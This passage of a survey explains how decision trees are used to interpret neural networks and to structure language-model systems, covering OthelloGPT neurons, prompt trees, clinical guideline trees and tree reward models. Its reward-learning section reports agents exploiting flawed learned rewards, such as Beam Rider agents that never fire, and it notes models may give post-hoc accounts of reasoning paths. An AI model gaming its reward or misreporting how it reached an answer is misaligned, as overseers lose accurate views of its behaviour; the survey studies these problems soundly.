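where z is the neuron's activation in a position, ẑ is the tree's prediction and z̄ is the neuron's average activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Suppose a neuron's activations in four positions are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the tree predicts 0, 0, 1 and 3. The tree's squared errors add up to 2. Predicting the average of 1 every time would give 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, so R² is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83.

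In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons have a tree with an R² above 0.7, though the tree can still leave up to 30 per cent of a neuron's variation unexplained. The other 1,135 neurons, more than half the layer, fall short of that threshold.

Some of these neurons may follow rules that are too long for the tree. A move that traps three discs on a diagonal involves one empty square, three of the opponent's discs and one of the player's, and a path of depth 4 can't test all five squares. Other neurons may only make sense as part of a group, or may respond to something other than a rule about squares.

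Trees still did better than the two alternatives Singh and colleagues tried, a weighted sum of a few facts and an older rule-learning program called RIPPER. The trees' splits also agreed best with the squares that each neuron's input weights emphasise. This is some evidence of faithfulness, because the comparison uses the neuron's weights and not just its outputs.

### Replacing neurons and switching them off

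A tree that predicts a neuron's activation could still be irrelevant to what the model does, because the model might barely use that neuron. Singh and colleagues therefore intervened in the network in two ways.

In the first experiment, they took the neurons with an R² above 0.7 and replaced them with their trees, across several layers at a time. The system's output was then

h(T(s), g(x)),

where s is the state of the board, T(s) stands for the trees' predictions, g(x) for the neurons left in place, and h for the rest of the network. Accuracy on legal moves stayed high, and the probabilities changed little. When they removed the same neurons, or fixed each one at its average activation, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what the rest of the network needs from these neurons.

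The experiment doesn't turn OthelloGPT into a set of rules, because it leaves the neurons with poor trees unchanged. The trees also take the true state of the board as input, which someone has to compute outside the network. This second limitation is less serious because Singh and colleagues also grew trees on the board as read from the model's internal values, and those trees predicted the neurons about equally well.

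The second experiment tests whether a neuron has the specific function its tree describes. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They then ablated the neurons whose rules match the first pattern by setting their activations to zero. If the trees are right, the model should assign the move a lower probability when only the first pattern makes it legal, but not when only the second does. The second case is a control, because any general damage from ablating these neurons should show up there too.

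The table shows the percentage of positions, averaged over squares, in which the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value.

| Probability falls below | Matched pattern, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares | Matched pattern, all 60 | Control, all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of original | 7.7 | 0.76 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 5% of original | 23.9 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 6.2 |
| 10% of original | 34.4 | 7.9 | 28.7 | 9.4 |

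On the outer squares, ablation nearly eliminates the move about ten times as often for the matched pattern as for the control. Singh and colleagues singled out these squares after finding weak results for the 12 squares nearest the centre, so the ratio over all 60 squares, about four, is safer to rely on.

The effect is selective but small in absolute terms. In about two thirds of positions on the outer squares, the move keeps more than a tenth of its original probability with every neuron matched to the pattern turned off. The model must therefore have other ways of detecting that the move is legal. These could involve neurons that the trees describe badly, or attention heads, which the trees don't cover. The matched neurons' rules are thus usually only part of the explanation for a move.

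Legal-move accuracy barely changed after the ablation, remaining at 99.8 per cent on the outer squares. The measure counts a prediction as correct if the legal moves rank above all the illegal ones. In one example, ablation lowered the model's score for the legal move D1 to 2.60, close to the 2.26 of illegal moves, but the prediction still counted as correct. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that these neurons did almost nothing.

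A tree also describes when a neuron responds but not what the response does. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose trees best matched the event "the disc on G2 was just flipped". Two of them update the model's internal board to show that G2 is "theirs", while the other two have different functions.

### Trees in place of every neuron or layer

OthelloGPT remains a neural network with some readable parts, but other researchers have tried to fit trees to an entire network. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method*, Wang, Wang and Tang (2020) fitted a tree to every neuron and connected the trees in the same layers as the original network. They rounded each neuron's output to 0 or 1 so that the trees in one layer could use the outputs of earlier trees as inputs.

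Their network for handwritten digits had two hidden layers, with 30 and 10 neurons, and classified 96.5 per cent of test images correctly. The linked trees classified 89.8 per cent correctly and agreed with the network on 89.5 per cent of images. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the network was only 48.8 per cent accurate, and the trees agreed with it on only 31.4 per cent of images. Rounding discards information at every neuron, and a mistake in one layer becomes a wrong input to the next.

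The rules also grow with the network's depth. If a tree in the last layer tests five neurons on its path, each of those neurons has a tree that tests five more, and each of those has a tree that tests five pixels, the complete explanation has up to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 pixel tests. This example is hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues report the same tendency in their examples.

In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) grew a separate tree for each layer of a digit-recognition network. Each tree predicts the digit from which neurons in its layer are on and which are off. The results below are for a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

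| Layer | Splits in the tree | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,682 | 89.60 |
| 2 | 1,341 | 95.67 |
| 3 | 184 | 97.47 |
| 4 | 33 | 97.77 |
| 7 | 9 | 97.85 |
| 10 | 9 | 97.81 |

The trees for the late layers are about as accurate as the network and have close to the minimum of nine splits needed to separate ten digits. But they are small because the earlier layers have already grouped the images, so that by the last layer most images of the same digit switch on the same neurons. One neuron is on only for zeros, and a tree that tests it reproduces the network's classification without explaining how the network reached it. The trees for the layers closest to the pixels might explain more, but they have thousands of splits.

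### Graph networks designed for conversion

The approach works better if the network's internal signals are simple from the start. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) designed such a network for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms in a molecule joined by bonds.

An ordinary graph neural network stores a list of numbers at each node. In every layer, each node receives messages from its neighbours, and a small internal network uses them to update the node's numbers. Müller and colleagues instead give each node one of at most ten states. The internal network uses the node's current state and the number of neighbours in each state to choose the node's next state. They train the whole system by gradient descent, using a smooth approximation of this choice.

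After training, they run the system on the training graphs and record what goes into and comes out of each internal network. They then fit a hard tree to each set of records and put it in that network's place. The inputs are counts and the outputs are states, so this is an ordinary classification task for a tree. A split can ask three kinds of question:

- Is the node in state 2?
- Does it have more than three neighbours in state 4?
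- Does it have more neighbours in state 1 than in state 5?

A final tree counts how many nodes are in each state and classifies the whole graph. The finished model contains no neural network.

Finally, they prune the trees together, removing a split if doing so doesn't lower the whole model's accuracy on held-out graphs. The table shows five of their seven real-world data sets, with accuracy in per cent. Size is the total number of splits in all the trees.

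| Data | Ordinary graph network | New design before conversion | After conversion to trees | After pruning | Splits before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 70 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 206, 9 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 87 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 248, 49 |
| COLLAB | 72 | 70 | 69 | 69 | 301, 30 |
| MUTAG | 88 | 88 | 88 | 85 | 59, 18 |
| Mutagenicity | 81 | 79 | 75 | 74 | 375, 91 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that their model performs almost identically to the ordinary network. This is true on most of the data sets, and the drop on MUTAG is smaller than the variation between runs. On Mutagenicity, however, the trees are seven points behind, and most of that loss comes from the conversion. The ordinary network was also small, with only 16 numbers per node, so the comparison doesn't show how the trees would compare with a large one.

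A reader can follow every step of the finished model because the tree in each layer defines the states that the next layer tests. In PROTEINS, the model classifies a protein as an enzyme if it has few enough nodes that represent certain chemical structures. The connections between nodes don't affect the result. In REDDIT-BINARY, the nodes are users in a discussion thread. The first layer finds users with many connections, the second finds their neighbours who also interact with others, and the last tree labels the thread "question and answer" if there are at least 25 such neighbours.

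The trees also exposed a mistake in how researchers had judged other explanations. MUTAG contains molecules that may cause genetic mutations, and several studies had treated a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) as the correct explanation for a positive answer. But every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so its presence can't distinguish the classes. One of Müller and colleagues' models is right 89 per cent of the time, and it labels a molecule mutagenic if at least four of its atoms have three connections, none of them to oxygen.

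In an artificial task, each graph contains either a house shape or a ring of five nodes. The model learned to recognise only the house, and answers "ring" whenever it doesn't find one. The tree makes this obvious because it has no test for a ring. A heat map of important nodes would be misleading for the rings, since no part of a ring contributed to the answer.

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, a related method for image transformers. A penalty during training leaves only a few neurons active for each image, and a rule-learning program derives if-then rules from those neurons. Unlike the node states in a graph, the neurons have no definitions that trace back to the input, so another algorithm has to name them.

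### Knowing the right inputs

Müller and colleagues report that their method has trouble when nodes have many input features, as in graphs of academic papers. In these cases, the first tree, which has to turn those features into a state, imitates its neural network badly. The method's successes are on graphs whose nodes have few or no features.

OthelloGPT is a favourable case for a similar reason. The rules of the game determine which facts matter, so Singh and colleagues could list 320 candidate inputs before looking at any neuron. A short program can calculate the exact value of each input from the list of moves, for any number of games. Earlier research had also shown that the model represents the board internally. Without this knowledge, they would have had to grow trees on the raw list of moves. Whether D1 is "theirs" can depend on every move so far, so even a simple rule about three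 squares could have needed an enormous tree.

Robot simulations offer a similar advantage. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) grew trees that predict the activations of single neurons in small control networks from the true state of the simulated world, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. Because a robot in use may not have access to the true state, they trained a second model to guess the tree's path from the neuron's activation, which adds another step that can go wrong.

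### Rules inside language models

Nobody has a list of the facts that matter for predicting text, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for readable logic inside language models. They use short rules instead of trees, though the rules often take the same OR-of-ANDs form that Singh and colleagues get from the paths of their trees.

One source of candidate inputs is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

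x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_n(x)d_n.

Each d_j is a fixed list of numbers, and f_j(x) is the strength of feature j, which is zero for most inputs. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that predict when such features are active in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. One first-layer feature is active on "then" if "If" came earlier. Its rule is an AND of two conditions, one on the current word and one on an earlier word. A feature with several rules is active if any of them applies.

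About 100 rules, far more than the 16 leaves of an Othello tree, were enough to describe a majority of the features well. The test was also fairly easy, because Friedman and colleagues compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with cases where it was inactive. They left out weak activations, which are harder to predict.

The rules worked less well in later layers, where they are also harder to read. In the first layer the inputs are words, but in later layers they are features from the layers below, which someone has to interpret before the rule can be understood. Many features also have exceptions. For example, "speaks" after the name of a Canadian city may make "English" more likely, but not if the city is Montreal.

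*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) uses a language model to suggest conditions that might matter for a task, which then serve as inputs to the rules. For arithmetic, these include "the first number is divisible by 3" and "the result is between 175 and 200". The rules predict when switching off a neuron will change whether the model under study answers correctly, whereas the Othello trees predict when a neuron is active.

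In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 influential neurons across six combinations of model and task. For 399 of them, or 23 per cent, the rule's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with what happened in new cases. Switching off all the neurons found for arithmetic made at least 97.6 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. This shows that the neurons matter together, but it is weak evidence for the rules, since most of the neurons don't have a good one.

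Words from a model's own vocabulary can also serve as inputs. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained to classify texts, for instance as positive or negative. It translates the models' internal values into scores for words, treats the highest-scoring words as "on", and fits a rule that predicts the classifier's answer from which words are on. On six tasks with two possible answers, rules with one word agreed with the classifier on 76.7 per cent of texts on average, and rules with 16 words on 88.8 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would agree on 50 to 57 per cent.

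The words are easy to misread. In one negative text, both "worse" and "amazing" were on, although neither appears in it. Gao and colleagues warn that each word labels an internal event and doesn't have its ordinary meaning, so a rule that contains "amazing" is less readable than it looks. The rules are also least reliable on texts that the classifiers got wrong, where a reader might need them most. On 281 such texts, the rules matched the classifier's answer only 66.2 per cent of the time.

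## What does a tree contribute to a system built around a language model?

Engineers can also leave a language model's internal workings alone and use a tree to control what the model does. The tree can choose which question the model answers next, act as a tool that the model calls, or supply the reward used in training. How much the tree's path explains varies by case.

### Trees of prompts

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model. To classify a film review, a program might give the model several labelled reviews followed by the new one, then check whether "positive" or "negative" is more probable as the next word. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) links many such prompts in a decision tree.

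In the main version, each candidate prompt contains labelled examples drawn at random from the training data. A program runs the model with each prompt on the training texts and turns each output into a yes or no. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm then uses these answers to choose, at each node, the prompt whose answers best separate the classes. The model's weights don't change.

To classify a new review, the program runs the prompt at the root, follows the branch that matches the model's answer, and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. The model answers each prompt separately and isn't given the tree.

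Morris and colleagues tested this on 13 text-classification tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2, a single few-shot prompt classified 73.1 per cent of texts correctly on average, while the tree classified 84.8 per cent correctly, using an average of 6.6 prompts per text. Part of this gain comes from using more training data than fits in a single prompt. An ensemble of 40 prompts, chosen for their accuracy on the training data, is a fairer comparison and reached 81.4 per cent. The tree was 3.4 points more accurate and used about a sixth as many prompts.

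The gains were uneven. On one set of film reviews, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 93.8 per cent, but on customer reviews it fell from 90.9 to 88.5. Trees also did worse than the other ways of combining prompts on some tasks when there was little training data. In a comparison by Morris and colleagues, a single tree of prompts over GPT-2 Large beat fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights for the task, on only three of 11 tasks.

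These trees aren't easy to read. A split in the main version checks whether the model answers "positive" after reading a particular set of example reviews, and nobody can say what property of the new review that tests. Morris and colleagues therefore also built trees from written instructions. In one tree for tweets, the root tests whether the emotion is love, and a later node tests whether it is anger. They report that instructions generally gave better accuracy than random examples, though someone has to write them for each new task. In another version, a language model proposes new questions at each node to suit the cases that reach it.

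### Letting a language model write the questions

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, developed this last idea into a method for growing a whole tree of yes-or-no questions. They score each question by Gini impurity, an alternative to entropy:

G = 1 − (p² + q²),

where p and q are the shares of the two classes. A group divided evenly has an impurity of 0.5. If a question splits it into two equal groups with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the impurity falls to 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32.

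No program can try every possible question the way an ordinary tree tries every threshold on every input, so Grari and colleagues start each node with an uninformative question and refine it. The first question asks whether a case belongs to "the positive class" without saying what that class is. The language model answers it for the training cases, then describes what distinguishes the cases it got right from those it got wrong. A program called TextGrad uses this description to have the model rewrite the question. After up to 20 rewrites, the algorithm keeps the version with the lowest impurity, divides the cases by the model's answers, and starts again in each branch.

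One of their tasks is to recognise tuberculosis from patients' descriptions of symptoms. One patient reports coughing blood, extreme fatigue and muscle pain, and another a runny nose and a sore throat. The resulting questions covered coughing up blood, fever, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes and fatigue, which medical sources also list. They also covered shortness of breath and severe pain, which those sources don't list, and missed four symptoms that the sources do list. In trees of depth 4, a patient's path had about three questions on average, each roughly 80 characters long.

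The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four small models for the methods that use a language model. In direct prompting, the model reasons in writing before it answers. DSPy is a program that uses the training data to search for a good prompt. The word tree is an ordinary decision tree whose inputs measure how often each word occurs.

| Task | Direct prompting | DSPy | Word tree | ACT |
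|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 62.3 | 65.1 | 78.8 | 72.8 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 97.2 | 92.7 | 99.0 |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | 84.5 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Film reviews | 94.1 | 95.2 | 66.8 | 95.1 |

ACT helps most where the model's general knowledge isn't enough. A language model's training doesn't cover which of this bank's customers will leave, so direct prompting does no better than guessing. ACT learns what matters from the labelled cases. On film reviews, where the models already did well, ACT makes almost no difference.

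The word tree beats ACT by six points on tuberculosis without using a language model, though ACT overtakes it with the strongest of the four models, reaching 82.3 per cent. The two trees are opaque in different places. A program can measure exactly how often "nasal" occurs, but a test on that number has little medical meaning and ignores context, so "no nasal congestion" counts as a mention. ACT's questions make sense to a reader, but the answers come from a language model that may misread the text and, as Grari and colleagues acknowledge, can still invent or contradict facts.

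### Following a clinical guideline

In medicine, guidelines that tell doctors when to test, treat or refer a patient often already contain a tree's questions and their order. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build trees from three guidelines, on headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. People then checked and corrected the trees.

One test note describes a 36-year-old woman whose headache reached its full intensity within seconds. At one node of the headache tree, the program uses GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to determine whether the patient has a thunderclap headache. If the answer is yes, the path ends with an instruction to send her to the emergency department. If it is no, the program moves to the next node. Some nodes combine several questions. For migraine, the program queries the model about three features separately and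 checks whether at least two are present, so the model doesn't have to count them. The program records every question, answer and branch.

Deng and colleagues tested the system on 323 invented patient notes. It referred every patient who needed a referral, but most of the patients needed one, including all 99 back-pain cases, 91 of the 96 prostate cases and 98 of the 128 headache cases. Its precision on the headache cases (the share of its referrals that were correct) was 0.82, so it wrongly referred 21 or 22 of the 30 patients who didn't need a referral. Its F1 score on those cases, which combines precision with the share of needed referrals it made, was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for referring everyone.

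Choosing the right action was harder. The average F1 score across actions was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache, which has 24 possible actions. The recorded paths show where the program went wrong. They were consistently shorter than the guideline's because the program stopped at an early, urgent node when it should have continued. Notes on headache often contain phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", and the system tended to refer these patients anyway. Such errors were less common for prostate cancer because its questions mostly compare a laboratory value with a threshold.

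As with the bird concepts, errors accumulate along a path. If the model had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, a healthy patient would have only about a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 questions without a false alarm. Deng and colleagues consider a bias towards caution reasonable in triage, but point out that unnecessary referrals cost money and lengthen waiting times.

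These results probably overstate how well the system would work in a clinic. A language model wrote the notes from the trees themselves, and for the thunderclap case it was told to state the diagnosis explicitly. Deng and colleagues also didn't test GPT-4o without a tree, so the study can't show how much the tree helped.

Zhou and Chen (2026) did make that comparison in *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, using 347 cases based on published reports of kidney cysts, masses near the ovary and thyroid nodules. Their structure is a graph instead of a strict tree, because different branches can lead to the same node. A language model builds the graph from the guideline, and a program follows it much as in CPGPrompt. Zhou and Chen checked the graph's 276 rules against the guidelines and found support for 96.4 per cent.

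GPT-4o alone, reasoning in writing, got 51.9 per cent of cases right, and with the graph it got 82.7 per cent. When a search program gave it relevant passages from the guideline instead, it got 80.1 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having the guideline's contents, and the graph adds only 2.6 points on average. The graph helped most with thyroid nodules (79.6 per cent against 67.0), where a decision depends on several features at once, but did worse than the passages for masses near the ovary (78.6 against 84.6).

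The best result came from Jev, a model that scores the possible answers to a question without writing any text. Its score rose from 57.3 per cent alone to 90.8 per cent with the graph, and it took under two seconds per case, while GPT-4o took 17 to 35 seconds with the same graph. The tree's contribution here may be partly practical, because a fast model can answer the individual questions once a program handles the logic. Zhou and Chen didn't give Jev the guideline passages, so its 33.5-point gain also combines the effects of the graph and the guideline's contents.

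The remaining errors include 11 thyroid cases in which the system treated "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", a different finding in the guideline, and took a branch for higher-risk nodules. The path records a "yes" to the question about irregular margins, so a radiologist can compare that answer with the report and find the mistake. This would be much harder with only an overall verdict. But the path doesn't explain why the model confused the terms. Zhou and Chen attribute the confusion to definitions that didn't contrast them, which an engineer can fix.

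*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) requires each node in a tree converted from a guideline to ask about a single finding in the patient and to quote the guideline sentences that justify the question. A reader can then check separately whether the question follows the guideline and whether the answer fits the patient.

### Giving the model the tree as text

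An engineer can also paste a guideline's tree into the prompt and ask for an answer. In *MedGUIDE* (2025), this raised the weighted accuracy of Meditron-70B, a medical language model, from 0.230 to 0.462. The model may write out steps that match the tree, but no program makes it take those steps, and it could reach its answer in some other way and describe the path afterwards. Deleting a branch from the pasted tree might not change the answer, whereas deleting one in CPGPrompt would change the outcome for every patient who reaches that branch.

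*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a model writes a short list of decision steps before answering a medical question. Training supervises the steps as well as the answer. This may make the steps more accurate, but they are still text the model produces, and the answer doesn't have to follow from them.

### The tree as a tool

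In the guideline systems, a program runs the tree and calls the language model when it needs an answer. The language model, or a program that manages it, can instead call the tree. *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (Kiruluta, 2025), a single-author preprint, proposes such a system.

Suppose a doctor's note describes a patient with a high fever and a fast pulse. One component turns the note into a list of measurements x, such as a temperature of 39.2 °C and a pulse of 118. A triage tree T tests these and returns its result together with the path, perhaps "temperature above 38, pulse above 100: possible sepsis". A language model L also assesses the patient and can consult other tools, such as a database of drug interactions. An "orchestrator" then merges the results:

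c = Ψ(x, T(x), L(x, c), z),

where z is whatever the other tools returned and c is the system's running record of what it has concluded. The c inside the brackets is the record so far, and the c on the left is the updated one.

The tree's contribution depends on the orchestrator, Ψ, which Kiruluta describes in three ways. In one description, it settles conflicts by priority rules. It could also be a network trained by reinforcement learning. In the analysis of how much computation the system needs, it is a linear combination of the tree's decision and the language model's.

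Suppose the linear version gives the tree a weight of 0.3 and the language model a weight of 0.7. If the tree's probability of sepsis is 0.8 and the language model's is 0.2, the combined value is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, and the system outputs "no sepsis". The log still contains a path through the tree that ends in "possible sepsis". This path will mislead anyone who reads it as the explanation for the output, because the language model's estimate outweighed the tree's.

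The tree's path can mislead even when the tree and the answer agree. If the language model outputs 0.9 and the tree outputs 0.8, the combined value is 0.87 and the answer is "sepsis". If the tree had output 0.1, the combined value would have been 0.66 and the answer would have been the same. The tree is a component of this system because its output affects the combined value, but in this case the language model alone determined the answer. Explaining that answer would require the weights and an account of the language model's reasoning, and a tree provides neither. Always giving the tree priority would avoid the problem, at least for the step from x to the answer.

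Kiruluta reports accuracy on three benchmarks. ProofWriter involves deciding whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and rules, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ARC consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples. The middle column shows accuracy when the system has no orchestrator and checks the language model's answer against a symbolic trace afterwards.

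| Benchmark | Language model alone (%) | With checking afterwards (%) | Full system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 78.3 | 82.6 | 85.5 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| ARC | 63.4 | 66.2 | 69.4 |

If the figures are accurate, roughly half of each gain comes from the simple check, but they are hard to evaluate. Kiruluta presents the results without identifying the baseline's language model or reporting variation between runs. Kiruluta also gives no example of a tree for any of the three benchmarks, and it isn't obvious what a decision tree would test in a school mathematics problem, so a reader can't tell what the tree contributed.

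The claims about interpretability have even less support. Kiruluta says that showing people the symbolic traces raised perceived trustworthiness by 22 per cent and cut debugging time by 35 per cent, but the user studies are "not shown". Perceived trustworthiness would also be a poor measure if the orchestrator had overruled the tree that produced the trace, since people would then be trusting an explanation of a different answer.

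A language model can also use tools to build a tree. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a model given a data table and a description of what each column means can view a tree, prune it, and replace parts of it in small steps. The splits compare columns with thresholds, so the finished tree can run without the language model. The tree contains every step from the data to the prediction, whatever reasoning the model used to build it.

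### Learning a reward from preferences

A tree can also influence a system during training, by supplying its reward. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want an agent or a language model to do, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of behaviours and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to give the preferred behaviours higher scores, and training adjusts the agent to earn a high score. The reward model is normally a neural network, so a developer can't easily check what it has learned to reward.

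In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) replaced this network with a soft tree like Frosst and Hinton's. Each leaf holds a reward, and a state's reward is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by their path probabilities.

To compare two sequences of states, A and B, they add up the rewards in each to get totals R_A and R_B. The model's probability that a person prefers B is

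exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the totals for A and B are 3 and 5, the predicted probability that the person prefers B is 0.88. The loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13, if the person preferred B, and −ln 0.12, or about 2.1, if they preferred A. Gradient descent adjusts the splits and the leaves to reduce the loss over all the pairs, so nobody has to label individual states with rewards.

After training, Kalra and Brown test both this soft version and a hard one, which uses only the most probable leaf.

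A tree that acts as a policy shows what the agent does in each state, while a reward tree shows what the agent's training encouraged.

### A fault that good performance concealed

Kalra and Brown first tested the method on the pole-balancing task. The intended reward is 1 for each step in which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. A program took the place of a person and compared pairs of sequences using this hidden rule. The sequences came from an agent acting at random, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The preferences therefore contained little evidence that the cart's position matters.

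The tree has three splits and four leaves. Each split depends on only two numbers, position and angle, so Kalra and Brown could draw it as a map showing which branch it sends each combination to. The maps show that the tree rewards small angles and has no clear boundary for the cart's position.

The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, that earned the intended reward after training.

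| Starting position | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge of the permitted track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

The agent trained with the hard tree performs perfectly from the usual starting position, so a developer who tested it only there would see nothing wrong. At the edge of the track, it fails almost at once. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a software bug that produces no error message. The neural network's reward had the same fault, but they could discover it only by training an agent and testing it in an unusual position, whereas the maps showed the tree's fault beforehand.

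The tree didn't prevent the fault, since it learned from the same biased data. Kalra and Brown also knew the intended reward, so they knew to look for a boundary on position. A developer who hadn't thought about the end of the track might have found the same maps reasonable.

### Rewards from images

Two further tests used grids where each square shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward for visiting it. With the digits 0 to 3, a tree with three splits was enough. The root separates 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, and the two splits below it separate the digits within each pair. Images of each split's weights show recognisable parts of the digits, such as the upright stroke of a 1. An agent trained with the soft tree earned 98.1 per cent of the best possible reward, compared with 95.3 per cent for the hard tree and 99.5 per cent for a neural network.

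With the digits 0 to 9 and a tree of depth 4, the figures were 97.3, 92.9 and 97.7 per cent. The hard tree also matched only 81.8 per cent of new preferences, compared with 90.8 per cent for the soft tree. Kalra and Brown admit it is hard to say exactly how this larger tree sorts the digits.

These results depend on leaves that can hold any reward between a minimum and a maximum. When each leaf's reward had to come from a list of possible rewards, performance fell to 71.7 per cent on the small grid and 79.6 per cent on the large one.

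The video games Breakout and Beam Rider were harder. The input is a stack of four video frames, and each split contains a small neural network, so a reader can't interpret the network's weights directly. Kalra and Brown instead sort game states by how strongly a split sends them left, and look at the states at both extremes. The reader has to guess from these examples what the split responds to, much as with the patches in a ProtoTree.

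In Breakout, the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball. The tree had learned to reward screens with many missing bricks, and nothing suggested that it detected hits. In Beam Rider, the player scores by shooting enemy ships. One split gave the full reward to states in which a shot seemed about to hit a ship, but no reward to states in which it had just hit one. Hitting a ship and losing a life both cause a yellow flash, and Kalra and Brown think the tree failed to distinguish the two events.

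The trained Beam Rider agents moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained with T-REX, a neural network reward, did the same. As with the pole, the fault was visible in the tree before any agent was trained, though the interpretation rests on a handful of example screens.

The trees also performed much worse than T-REX in these games. Kalra and Brown report the average over the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of a few very good or bad runs. By this measure, the best soft trees scored 29.3 in Breakout, against 48.9 for T-REX, and 94.9 in Beam Rider, against 254.9. The best hard trees, which are easier to read, scored 16.6 and 64.1. Kalra and Brown suggest that a hard tree's rewards may be too sparse to guide learning, because many different states get the same value.

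### Reward models for language models

Kalra and Brown leave the reward models used for language models to future work. A tree like theirs would need readable inputs, and a prompt with its response is just a long piece of text. One possible source of such inputs is Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Their reward model isn't a tree, but it first gives each response 19 scores for named attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gating network, reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count. The final reward is

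R = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉,

where the r's are the attribute scores after a correction for length, and the g's are weights that add up to 1. A question about a dangerous subject can then put more weight on safety, and a mathematics problem more on correctness.

This model scores 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher. The single-score model that Wang and colleagues based it on scores 83.6. A reward model with 340 billion parameters, compared with this model's 8 billion, scores 89.3. Naming the attributes therefore didn't reduce accuracy in this case.

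A reader can see from the weights that, say, 60 per cent of a response's reward came from its length. But the gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, so the reader can't see why it produced those weights. A tree could replace the network, with splits such as "is the safety score below 0.3?" and a reward at each leaf. This would make a concept bottleneck model with a tree as its final step, and the path through the tree would show exactly how the scores led to the reward.

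The scores would still come from a language model, and they may measure more than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues found that most of the attribute scores were strongly correlated with verbosity. A tree that split on the raw "helpfulness" score could therefore reward long answers without any split on length. Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, chosen so that the correlation is zero on a reference set of responses. This removes the overall correlation, but the scores could still be linked to length for particular kinds of prompt, and a tree's lower splits deal with such subsets.

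## How much accuracy does a tree cost, and does giving it only some cases help?

Most neural-backed trees came within about a point of the accuracy of the networks they modified, while the tree on hard bird concepts scored almost 38 points below its black box. Figures like these are hard to compare because the accuracy a tree appears to lose depends on its inputs and on how accurate the other model is.

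### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test trains the tree and the black box on the same cases with the same inputs, and scores both on the same new cases. Researchers should also tune the black box by trying several settings and keeping the one that does best on held-out cases. Otherwise, the tree may do better only because the black box was poorly tuned. They also need to state the tree's size, since a tree with thousands of leaves could match the black box's accuracy without being readable.

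If a front end computes the tree's inputs, the loss has two parts:

total loss = (A_raw − A_inputs) + (A_inputs − A_tree).

A_raw is the accuracy of the best model on the raw data, A_inputs is the accuracy of the best model limited to the tree's inputs, and A_tree is the accuracy of the tree itself. A_raw − A_inputs is the accuracy lost by limiting the inputs, and A_inputs − A_tree is the further accuracy lost by using a tree. In one such comparison on the bird data, 28.3 points were lost to the concepts used as inputs and 9.6 to the tree, so an engineer who wanted more accuracy would start with the concepts.

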